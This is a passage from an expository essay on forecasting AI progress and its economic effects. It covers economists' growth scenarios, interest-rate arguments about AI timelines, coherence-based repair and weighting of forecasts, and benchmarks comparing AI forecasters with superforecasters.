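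In the rapid scenario, economists also expect 55% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 and 6% of those to be unemployed, so about 52% of adults would still have jobs. They expect white-collar workers to make up 20% to 21% of the labor force, about the same as in 2025. Yet in this scenario, AI has surpassed all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers by 2030.

Economists explained their growth forecasts mainly by pointing to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Some also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. But in the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. They must also think this assistance makes each hour only modestly more productive, or that the remaining human tasks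 will limit overall output. For example, a hospital that automates everything except nursing can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after.

Whether 3.5% is too low depends on which economic theory is right. The institute's review of earlier work cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. It also cites a paper that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. An auditor who accepts one of these views will find forecasts based on the other absurd.

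The economists disagreed much more about the effects of AI than about its progress. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance in their GDP forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. Most of the remaining variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. This suggests that their low growth forecasts reflect views about the economy rather than a failure to consider advanced AI, although two economists may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario.

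The survey's design may also have kept the growth forecasts low. Participants saw past growth rates prominently displayed while they answered, and the institute acknowledges that participants may have relied too much on these rates. The institute could measure this effect by hiding the rates from a random half of participants.

Experts have also kept underestimating AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. But even large corrections to the AI forecasts would hardly change the economists' overall growth forecast. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the other scenarios to rapid progress would raise it by only about 0.1 percentage points, because the economists expect rapid progress to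 add so little to growth.

Forecasts of AI's broader impact also fit awkwardly with forecasts of AGI. In the spring 2026 survey, experts gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture. The median expert's answers gave only about a 22% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. Someone who held both views would give at least a 13% chance to AI rivaling agriculture without recognized AGI. That outcome is possible, since the survey's definition of AGI is demanding, but I suspect many experts had only a vague idea of what "as important as agriculture" would mean by 2040.

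### From interest rates to AI timelines

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compare beliefs about AI with long-term interest rates. Their argument has six steps:

1. Transformative AI would either make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or cause human extinction.
2. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, because they expect to be much richer or dead.
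3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise.
4. Long-term rates reflect what investors expect, because markets are good at combining information.
5. Real rates over 30 to 50 years are low.
6. So either transformative AI is unlikely in that time, or markets are badly wrong.

The last two steps come from the earlier forum post in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument. In a simple version of the standard model, the real rate is roughly

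r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of an outcome that makes savings pointless, g is expected consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% adds 6 percentage points to the real rate. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

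Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Pricing Transformative AI* that extinction and unlimited abundance have the same effect on bond prices, because nobody needs savings in either case. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from a rise in real rates whether investors expected abundance or extinction.

Even strong beliefs about such outcomes would raise long-term rates only moderately. If investors see a 50% chance that savings will be pointless within 30 years, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years loses half its value, which adds about 2.3 percentage points to its yearly rate. A 20% chance adds only about 0.7 points. Government borrowing or an aging population could easily hide a change that small, so low rates are better evidence against near-certainty than against a 20% chance.

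Economists might reject the first step. Someone who expects machines to do most jobs by 2030 but growth to stay at 3.5% wouldn't expect real rates to rise much. Low rates could mean that bond investors think like the economists in the survey.

The second step depends on what growth consists of, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues. If AI made existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar in the future would matter less. But if it led to an expensive treatment that added 50 years of healthy life, people might save more now to afford it.

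Chow and colleagues provide evidence for the third step. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster when real rates on inflation-linked bonds were higher. They found similar results with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. However, none of this evidence includes growth near 30%, and the periods in the four-country comparison overlap, so they are not independent observations.

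The fourth step requires investors to act on their beliefs about AI. A trader who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. A trader who expects extinction can't expect to profit later. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*).

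The newest evidence makes the argument harder to use. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) compares US government bond yields before and after 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier date for general AI. So yields fell on good AI news, although the simple model predicts a rise.

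If that model is right, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. These numbers are hard to believe, because if the effects lasted and added up, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is most of the growth investors could normally expect. Either yields recovered later, or the model's explanation for their fall is wrong.

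There are several other possible reasons:

- Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which the rate on safe assets falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. This can happen if the gains go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer.
- Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. On their account, good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer.
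- Wealthy households may save most of their gains from AI, which would raise the demand for safe bonds.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much AI labor they control. Interest rates then rise to between 10% and 16%. Maresca has thus shown that the same expectation could push rates far up or almost to zero, depending on the model. An investor who expects transformative AI soon and buys long-term bonds at low yields therefore isn't necessarily contradicting themselves.

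### When the auditor is the one who is wrong

An auditor needs a view of how the world works to call a combination of forecasts implausible, and that view can be wrong. Suppose two auditors review forecasts for A and B. One expects robots to improve slowly and thinks P(B given A) should be 40%, while the other expects them to improve quickly and thinks it should be 90%. Each keeps the forecast for A and changes the forecast for B to fit their own estimate.

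| Forecasts for A and B | Change by the auditor who expects slow robots | Change by the auditor who expects fast robots |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 28% | 16 points | 1 point |
| 30% and 12% | none | 15 points |

The two auditors rank the forecasters in opposite orders. Their scores mostly measure how much each forecaster disagrees with the auditor about robots. FutureSearch could test its reviewer by comparing the changed forecasts with known outcomes, but nobody can do this yet for forecasts about 2035. Testing a reviewer on next month's elections may not show whether it has good judgment about robots.

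An auditor can often avoid relying on their own opinion by asking the forecaster one more question. If the forecaster who gave 30% and 28% says, when asked separately, that B has a 50% chance if A happens, the three answers break the conditional rule, because 50% of 30% is 15%, not 28%. This is a strict contradiction regardless of the auditor's views on robots. If the forecaster says 93%, the answers are coherent and the auditor only disagrees with them.

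The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists directly about growth in the rapid scenario. They could have answered that the AI in that scenario would transform the economy, but their median forecast was 3.5%. An auditor who finds that number absurd needs evidence about how economies absorb new technology, because another consistency check won't show whether the number is right.

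## Repairing and weighting inconsistent forecasts

An auditor who finds a contradiction between two forecasts can also try to repair it. The simplest method is projection, which replaces incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones. For the forecaster who gave 30% to A (remote office work) and 42% to B (every occupation), the nearest coherent pair is 36% and 36%. This pair will get a better Brier score than the original whatever happens by 2035, and the auditor doesn't need to know which answer was wrong.

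### A better score in every outcome

De Finetti, who proved the theorem about Dutch books, also showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower total squared error in every possible outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the same for a broad class of scores. They also proved the converse, that any alternative to a coherent set of forecasts scores worse than it in at least one outcome.

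We can see why by drawing the two forecasts as a point in a square, with the probability of A on the horizontal axis and the probability of B on the vertical axis. If neither event happens, the outcome is the bottom left corner, (0, 0). If only A happens, it is the bottom right corner, (1, 0), and if both happen, it is the top right corner, (1, 1). Coherent forecasts fill the triangle between these three corners, and the forecaster's point, (0.30, 0.42), lies just outside it. The summed squared error is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the outcome's corner. Moving the point to the nearest point of the triangle, (0.36, 0.36), brings it closer to all three corners.

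The proof relies on the fact that such a move reduces the squared distance to any corner by at least the squared length of the move, which here is 0.06² + 0.06² = 0.0072.

| By the end of 2035 | Error of 30% and 42% | Error of 36% and 36% | Gain on A | Gain on B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2664 | 0.2592 | −0.0396 | 0.0468 | 0.0072 |
| A alone | 0.6664 | 0.5392 | 0.0804 | 0.0468 | 0.1272 |
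| Both | 0.8264 | 0.8192 | 0.0804 | −0.0732 | 0.0072 |

The Brier score improves by at least half as much, 0.0036.

The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total. The repair makes the forecast for A worse if neither event happens, and the forecast for B worse if both happen. Someone who needs only the forecast for B, perhaps to plan a pension system, has no guarantee that the repair will improve it.

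The theorem also requires a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who believes an event is 60% likely. Under squared error, this person expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%, so the honest forecast has the better expected score. Under absolute error, the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, which gives the person a reason to exaggerate. Without a proper rule, a repair may also fail to improve the score. Under absolute error, moving A and B to 36% leaves their total penalty unchanged at 0.72 if neither event happens and at 1.28 if both do.

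Different proper scoring rules lead to slightly different repairs. Under a logarithmic score, both forecasts should move to about 35.8%, the same price the bettor reached in the logarithmic market. The bettor's guaranteed profit of 0.016 equals the smallest improvement this repair can make to the forecaster's logarithmic score. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to many scores that aren't simple sums over the questions.

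### Combining a panel's forecasts

The usual way to combine a panel's forecasts is to average them. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) point out in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* that averaging works well only if every expert is coherent and answers every question. Real experts contradict themselves and skip questions they know little about.

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed an alternative, the coherent approximation principle. It pools all the experts' forecasts and finds the coherent set with the smallest total squared difference from them. If each expert's forecasts are coherent and all the experts answer the same questions, the result is the simple average of their forecasts.

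Finding this set exactly can take impractically long when there are many linked questions. A faster method comes from Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. It repairs a few forecasts at a time:

1. Average all the forecasts of each event, and give the event a weight equal to the number of people who forecast it.
2. Choose small groups of linked events, such as an event and its negation, or a combination of two events and its parts.
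3. Replace the forecasts in the first group with the nearest coherent ones. Then do the same for the next group, using the updated numbers.
4. Go through all the groups again until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose equal numbers of people forecast A, B and C (an electrician's work), and the average forecasts are 30% for A, 42% for B and 20% for C. B implies both A and C, so its forecast should be no higher than either of theirs. The first repair moves A and B to their midpoint, 36%. The second moves B and C to 28%, halfway between 36% and 20%. The forecasts are now coherent at 36%, 28% and 28%, so the method stops.

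The nearest coherent forecasts would have been about 31% for all three events. The fast method usually finds a good set of forecasts rather than the best one, although no step can increase the total squared error. It can also miss a contradiction that involves more events than any of its groups contains.

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five panels from earlier studies. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, of which 10 were simple and 24 were combinations such as "this stock rises and that one doesn't". The table shows average Brier scores.

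| Panel and subject | People | Original forecasts | Each person's forecasts repaired | Plain average of the panel | Coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Students, the economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Fans, first basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Fans, second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
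| Homeowners, housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts lowered the average Brier score by 9% to 19%. The coherent approximation then scored 3% to 14% better than the plain average. For the largest panel, the calculation took about ten seconds, while Osherson and Vardi's own program had taken hours.

The theorem guaranteed that repair would lower these scores, so the experiments measure only the size of the reduction. The gains also look less impressive for stocks and housing, where the original forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything. Even with their own forecasts repaired, the average person on these two panels would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

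A better test uses a measure that the theorem doesn't cover. Predd and colleagues took the average probability people gave to events that happened and subtracted the average they gave to events that didn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores zero. Repairing each person's own forecasts raised this difference on all five panels, for example from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners, so the repaired forecasts better distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't. The coherent approximation, which combines the panel's forecasts, did worse on this measure than each person's own repaired forecasts on four of the five panels.

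### Giving coherent people more weight

Projection treats careful and careless forecasters alike. If careless forecasters contradict themselves more, giving them less weight could improve a panel's combined forecast. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) tried this in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, using nearly half a million forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than the unweighted coherent approximation.

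Their formula starts with the distance between a person's original and repaired forecasts, called ι (iota). For the forecaster who gave 30% and 42%, ι is √0.0072, or 0.085. The person's weight is then

w = e^(−βι),

where β sets how heavily to penalize incoherence. At β = 0, everyone counts equally.

Suppose this forecaster joins a panel with two others. One has studied the subject and gives A 60% and B 24%. The other has no idea and answers 50% to both.

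| | Repaired forecasts for A and B | Weight at β = 0 | Weight at β = 10 | Weight at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts themselves | 36% and 36% | 1 | 0.43 | 0.0002 |
| Has studied the subject | 60% and 24% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has no idea | 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel's forecast | | 49% and 37% | 52% and 37% | 55% and 37% |

The method gives less weight to the forecaster whose answers contradict each other, but it gives the one who knows nothing about the subject as much weight as the one who has studied it. Asking more questions might separate these two, but only if the questions involve consistency rules that a forecaster would break by answering 50% to everything.

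Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used extra questions for this purpose. They asked 58 psychology students about 60 topics in general knowledge, with four statements for each. One set was:

- Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon.
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man on the moon.
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon.
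- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man on the moon.

Thirty of the students rated one statement from every topic before returning to any topic. The other 28 rated all four statements about a topic in a row.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalyzed these answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023). They drew simulated panels of up to 100 people from the students, so the larger panels included the same students several times. They repaired every student's answers before weighting them, which separates the benefit of weighting from the benefit of repair.

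Weighting reduced the mean absolute error by up to 21.4%. The best formula ranked people by coherence, as in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan and colleagues, 2019). The 21.4% is the best result from hundreds of combinations of formula, β and panel size, so anyone who has to choose these in advance should expect a smaller reduction. But the improvement was reliable. Among the students who saw related statements far apart, the weighted forecasts beat the unweighted ones in all 1,000 simulations once the panel reached 11 people, while the other group needed a panel of 27.

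Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart, even though people are less coherent when the statements are spread out. A student who knows that Armstrong came first will rate that statement 100% and the one about Aldrin 0%, however many questions lie between them, but a student who is guessing probably won't remember the earlier guess and may contradict it. When the statements appear together, the guesser can use simple arithmetic to make the numbers consistent, as language models do when they answer related questions in a single chat.

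For the same reason, the researchers got better results when they ignored the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. Students who answered 50% to both satisfied this rule only because they did not know the answer.

Collins and colleagues also reanalyzed four experiments with 2,858 people about a fictional island with two species of turtle. Participants learned some probabilities, such as how common each species was and how often it carried a certain gene. They then estimated others, such as the chance that a turtle with the gene belonged to one species. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. But four participants answered 50% to everything, which happened to be coherent, and under the harshest weighting their answers made some large panels less accurate than smaller ones.

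Collins and colleagues conclude that coherence and accuracy can be correlated for two reasons. On turtle questions, people can work out the right answer from the rules of probability alone, so those who can apply the rules are both coherent and accurate. On questions about the moon landing, people who know the answer are coherent without having to think about probability.

Neither reason applies well to AI in 2035. Nobody knows yet how fast robots will improve, and nobody can work it out from the rules of probability. Harsh weighting also favors people who are coherent and certain, even when they are certain of something false, so the believer in the machine in Reykjavik would get the maximum weight.

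### Can coherence identify good forecasters?

An organization that wants good AI forecasts might give applicants a coherence test, because it can mark the test immediately. This works only if people who are coherent on one set of questions are also accurate on others.

Collins and colleagues tested this by weighting each student's answers on one topic by how coherent the student had been on the other 59. The weighting helped only slightly when related statements were far apart, and hardly at all when they were together. It helped more on the turtle questions, where the same skill produces both coherence and accuracy. Testing forecasters' coherence on weather or election questions could therefore be very little help in predicting who will be right about AI.

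Earlier studies by George Wright, Peter Ayton and their coauthors found no consistent relationship between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that those studies had too few participants. Those studies also measured incoherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel, but measured accuracy in a way that didn't. Someone whose probabilities added up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next could look perfectly coherent on average.

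Later research is more encouraging. Collins and colleagues report that Barbara Mellers and others found in 2017 that superforecasters, who had scored in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, were more coherent than other forecasters. But most people who pass a coherence test can still be ordinary forecasters. Suppose an employer gives applicants a test that 80% of superforecasters and 30% of everyone else would pass. If 2% of applicants are superforecasters, only about 5% of those who pass will be. Choosing from that group more than doubles the employer's chance of picking a superforecaster, but the employer still needs to check how applicants' past forecasts turned out.

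Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, since they rarely learn quickly whether their analysts were right. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested 50 British intelligence analysts on an invented case. The analysts had to estimate the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's size and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were among its members. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

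Half the analysts had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and had to use it. In this method, analysts rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then count only the evidence against each hypothesis. The US government's manual describes the method as highly effective, but the estimates of the analysts who used it were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the others'. In both groups, the probabilities of the parts tended to add up to more than the probability of the whole, as they had for the doctors in Tel Aviv.

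Repairing the analysts' probabilities so they obeyed the rules, and then combining them across analysts, reduced the mean absolute error by 61%. This figure includes the benefit of averaging many people's answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of repair alone. The case also resembles the turtle questions more than a forecast about AI, because the analysts had all the numbers they needed.

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared the same method with one based on Bayes' theorem in a further experiment. According to Collins and colleagues, weighting by coherence worked best in that experiment when the panel was small and its members were mostly coherent.

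### Repairing a language model's forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that looks for contradictions in a language model's answers and repairs them before giving a forecast. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as its negation, and asks the model each question separately. It then finds the pair of probabilities that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's two answers, and returns the probability for the original question as its forecast.

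ArbitrageForecaster's forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster would answer the first question by comparing it with the second, giving about 55%. It would answer the second by comparing it with the third, giving about 65%, so the two answers would still be ten points apart. Paleka and colleagues applied the program to its own output, up to four times in a row, to reduce such contradictions.

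They tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on three rules. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program was repairing, most for negation and least for expected evidence, and more rounds made them more consistent still. But the forecasts didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules, or more accurate.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score, because the total includes the related questions that the program wrote. Paleka and colleagues wanted better forecasts for the original questions. If the model answers the related questions less well than the original ones, the repair can improve the related answers while making the original forecasts worse.

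Yuan and colleagues provide evidence that giving equal weight to the forecasts for an event and its negation can mix better forecasts with worse ones. Their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, had a Brier score of 0.152 on a set of questions and a worse score of 0.176 on their negations. The two sets are about the same events, so a consistent forecaster would have had almost the same score on both.

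### Reading the reasons

Knowing the reasons behind two conflicting forecasts helps in deciding which one to change. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The first forecast might rest on a dispute within the candidate's party, and the second on the economy and the polls. Projection would set both to 45%. Someone who read the reasons could combine the evidence, and might conclude that both numbers were too high.

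Yuan and colleagues trained a model to do this in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one, including its negation, alternatives that cover every other outcome, and easier or harder versions. The average group has about seven questions.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the whole group and gives a new probability for each question.

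They trained the smaller model on questions from ForecastBench whose outcomes were known by the end of February 2026. The training gave about equal weight to penalties for inaccurate forecasts, contradictions, and large changes to GPT-5.1's probabilities. They tested the model on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule.

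Yuan and colleagues also tried simpler methods and versions of their own method with one part removed. The last column covers negations and sets of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method, but no penalty for contradictions in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
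| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Full method, but without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |

The reasons clearly matter. Without them, the trained model did only about as well as projection.

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from having a model trained on past outcomes read several sets of reasons, rather than from resolving contradictions. Removing the penalty for contradictions made no statistically significant difference to accuracy compared with the full method. Neither did replacing the related questions with ten separate answers to the same question, which prevented the model from comparing related forecasts.

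The full method's lead over a simple average of ten forecasts also wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). Someone who only wants more accurate forecasts could reasonably ask a model the same question ten times and average the answers. The full method is more useful for someone who needs forecasts that are both accurate and consistent with each other, for example to compare the costs of several policies.

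### What repair does to AI timelines

For AI timelines, the most important limitation of projection is that it doesn't reveal whether a forecaster is too bullish or too sceptical. It moves forecasts of 30% and 42% to 36% each, whatever the right forecasts are. The table shows how much this helps for three possible pairs of right forecasts. Errors are squared distances from the right forecasts, summed over A and B.

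| Right forecasts for A and B | Error before repair | Error after repair | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% and 36% | 0.007 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% and 70% | 0.328 | 0.309 | 6% |
| 5% and 2% | 0.223 | 0.212 | 5% |

If the forecaster is far too sceptical about AI, or far too bullish, about 95% of the error survives. In general, the repair reduces the error by

0.0072 + 0.12 × (right forecast for A − right forecast for B).

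This formula depends only on the gap between the right forecasts, not on their levels. If both were 50 points higher, the repair would help exactly as much, but the remaining bias could be very large.

Repair also spreads a single error over all the related answers. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of three milestones and 42% to an event B that implies all three. Projection sets all four forecasts to 33%. If 30% was right for all four, projection reduces the error in B from 12 points to three but makes the three correct forecasts three points too high.

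The result is worse if B was the better forecast. Perhaps the forecaster answered the other three questions a year ago, then reconsidered only B after seeing a new model. If 45% is right for all four, the forecast for B was only three points too low, and projection makes it 12 points too low. The total error still falls, as the theorem guarantees, but the three old answers outweigh the new one. This could easily happen on platforms like Metaculus, where one question's forecasts may be much more recent than another's.

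An auditor can reduce this problem by giving more weight to newer or better-supported forecasts. If B counts nine times as much as each of the others, projection sets all four forecasts to 39%. But the contradiction doesn't show how much weight each forecast deserves, so the auditor has to base the weights on other evidence, such as the dates of the forecasts or the forecaster's reasons.

In surveys, the weights can depend on how many people happened to get each question. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. Projection with equal weights would set both to 23.5%. Weighting each milestone by its number of respondents would raise that to about 28%, only because more people got the question about HLMI.

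Reading the reasons would help most when related forecasts are based on different evidence. The forecast for A might account for the latest software agents, while the forecast for B leaves them out but accounts for how slowly robots have improved. A model that read both could use the first to improve the forecast for office work and the second to lower the forecast for every occupation. But if all the forecasts assume that progress will slow next year, their reasons agree, and a model that reads them would find no disagreement to reconcile.

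Training on past outcomes could in principle correct a shared bias, since a model might learn that its forecasts of AI progress had usually been too low. But it could learn this only from milestones with known outcomes. A model trained on outcomes from 2025 and 2026 would probably learn to raise forecasts of AI progress, and would keep raising them for 2035 even if progress had slowed by then.

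## Judging forecasters that are better than people

An auditor who knows more than the forecaster can often spot a bad forecast by reading it. This stops working when the forecaster is more accurate than the auditor. AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, so an auditor's opinion is becoming a poor standard for judging them.

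### How AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems against superforecasters. Its July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions for each question, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results can't prove that two forecasters are equally good, but the institute thinks they fit parity better than an AI lead. Its earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, had projected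 parity for late 2026. At that time the superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against the best model's 0.101.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although teams usually do better. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. A second piece, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that developers now know what kinds of questions to expect, and that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions. A third, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a survey respondent who warned that, with so many systems entering, one would eventually beat the human score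 by chance. The benchmark may also favor people in one way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices that ForecastBench shows them, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score that copying would get on questions from forecasting platforms and markets. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

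| Forecaster, August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Copying the price alone would therefore not produce Cassi AI's score. It would have improved the scores of most other entries, because 442 of the 527 that Dominus tested did clearly worse than the price. After a correction for the number of entries, none did clearly better than the price. That includes the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

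Metaculus avoids the outdated human baseline by running new contests between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led the bot team by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes a leaderboard from the Metaculus Cup, which ranks people and bots together. Bots held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August.

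AI may still be behind on conditional forecasts, which many consistency checks require. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones, apparently because models didn't fully understand what a condition meant. The experts he spoke to expected AI to improve at them gradually, and thought it was still worse than top superforecasters. A model that misunderstands conditions can fail a conditional check even if its picture of the world is accurate.

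### Seeing that two answers conflict

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for forecasters and other systems that people can't correct. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still see that two answers can't both be right. The researchers tried these checks on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

Chess engines play so much better than people that nobody can reliably correct their evaluation of a position. But anyone who knows the rules can tell when two positions must be worth the same. If a player has only one legal move, making that move can't change who should win. Reflecting a position without pawns can't change it either, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction. Fluri and colleagues ran such checks on one of these engines, Leela Chess Zero, and found equivalent positions that it evaluated in opposite ways.

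The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasting. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would improve and then get worse, even though a record can only improve. The researchers also asked a language model whether to grant defendants bail, then changed the defendants' criminal records and asked again. A longer criminal record shouldn't help a defendant, but in one case the model granted bail only after they had added a felony. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so these tests don't show how often current ones make such mistakes.

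The chess result also shows why a contradiction isn't a reason to go back to human judgment. Some of Leela's evaluations contradicted each other, but it would still have beaten any person. An auditor who finds a contradiction in a strong forecaster's predictions has found a mistake, but may not have a more accurate forecaster to use instead.

Paleka and colleagues extended the idea to events as late as 2028 with a set of 3,000 consistency checks. An auditor can measure a model's consistency on these questions now, then find out in 2028 whether the most consistent models were the most accurate. The comparison will be fair only for models that answered early, because newer models finish training after more of the events have happened. The questions are also public, so developers could train on them.

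### What passing the checks is worth

The case for trusting a consistent forecaster depends on four claims:

- The right forecasts are coherent.
- A forecaster who gives incoherent answers has therefore made a mistake.
- It is hard to pass many different checks without a good picture of the world.
- More consistent forecasters are more accurate, even among forecasters who are better than people.

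An auditor who wants to find mistakes needs only the two claims about coherence. These claims are solid as long as the test works, but the test can be faulty. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested small language models in Russian and English. In one version, an answer option was a Cyrillic letter that also began the Russian word for "true", which reversed many answers. Contradictions between versions of the same question revealed that the fault was in the test rather than the models.

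Trusting a forecaster because it passes consistency checks also requires the claims about world knowledge and accuracy, which are weaker. The experiments that linked greater consistency to greater accuracy compared models of very different quality. Differences in consistency among the best forecasters may be too small to be useful. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol was only 0.4 percentage points more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, and a different choice of problems could easily reverse that order. Nobody has measured the link among forecasters that are clearly better than people, because no such forecasters seem to exist yet outside narrow kinds of questions.

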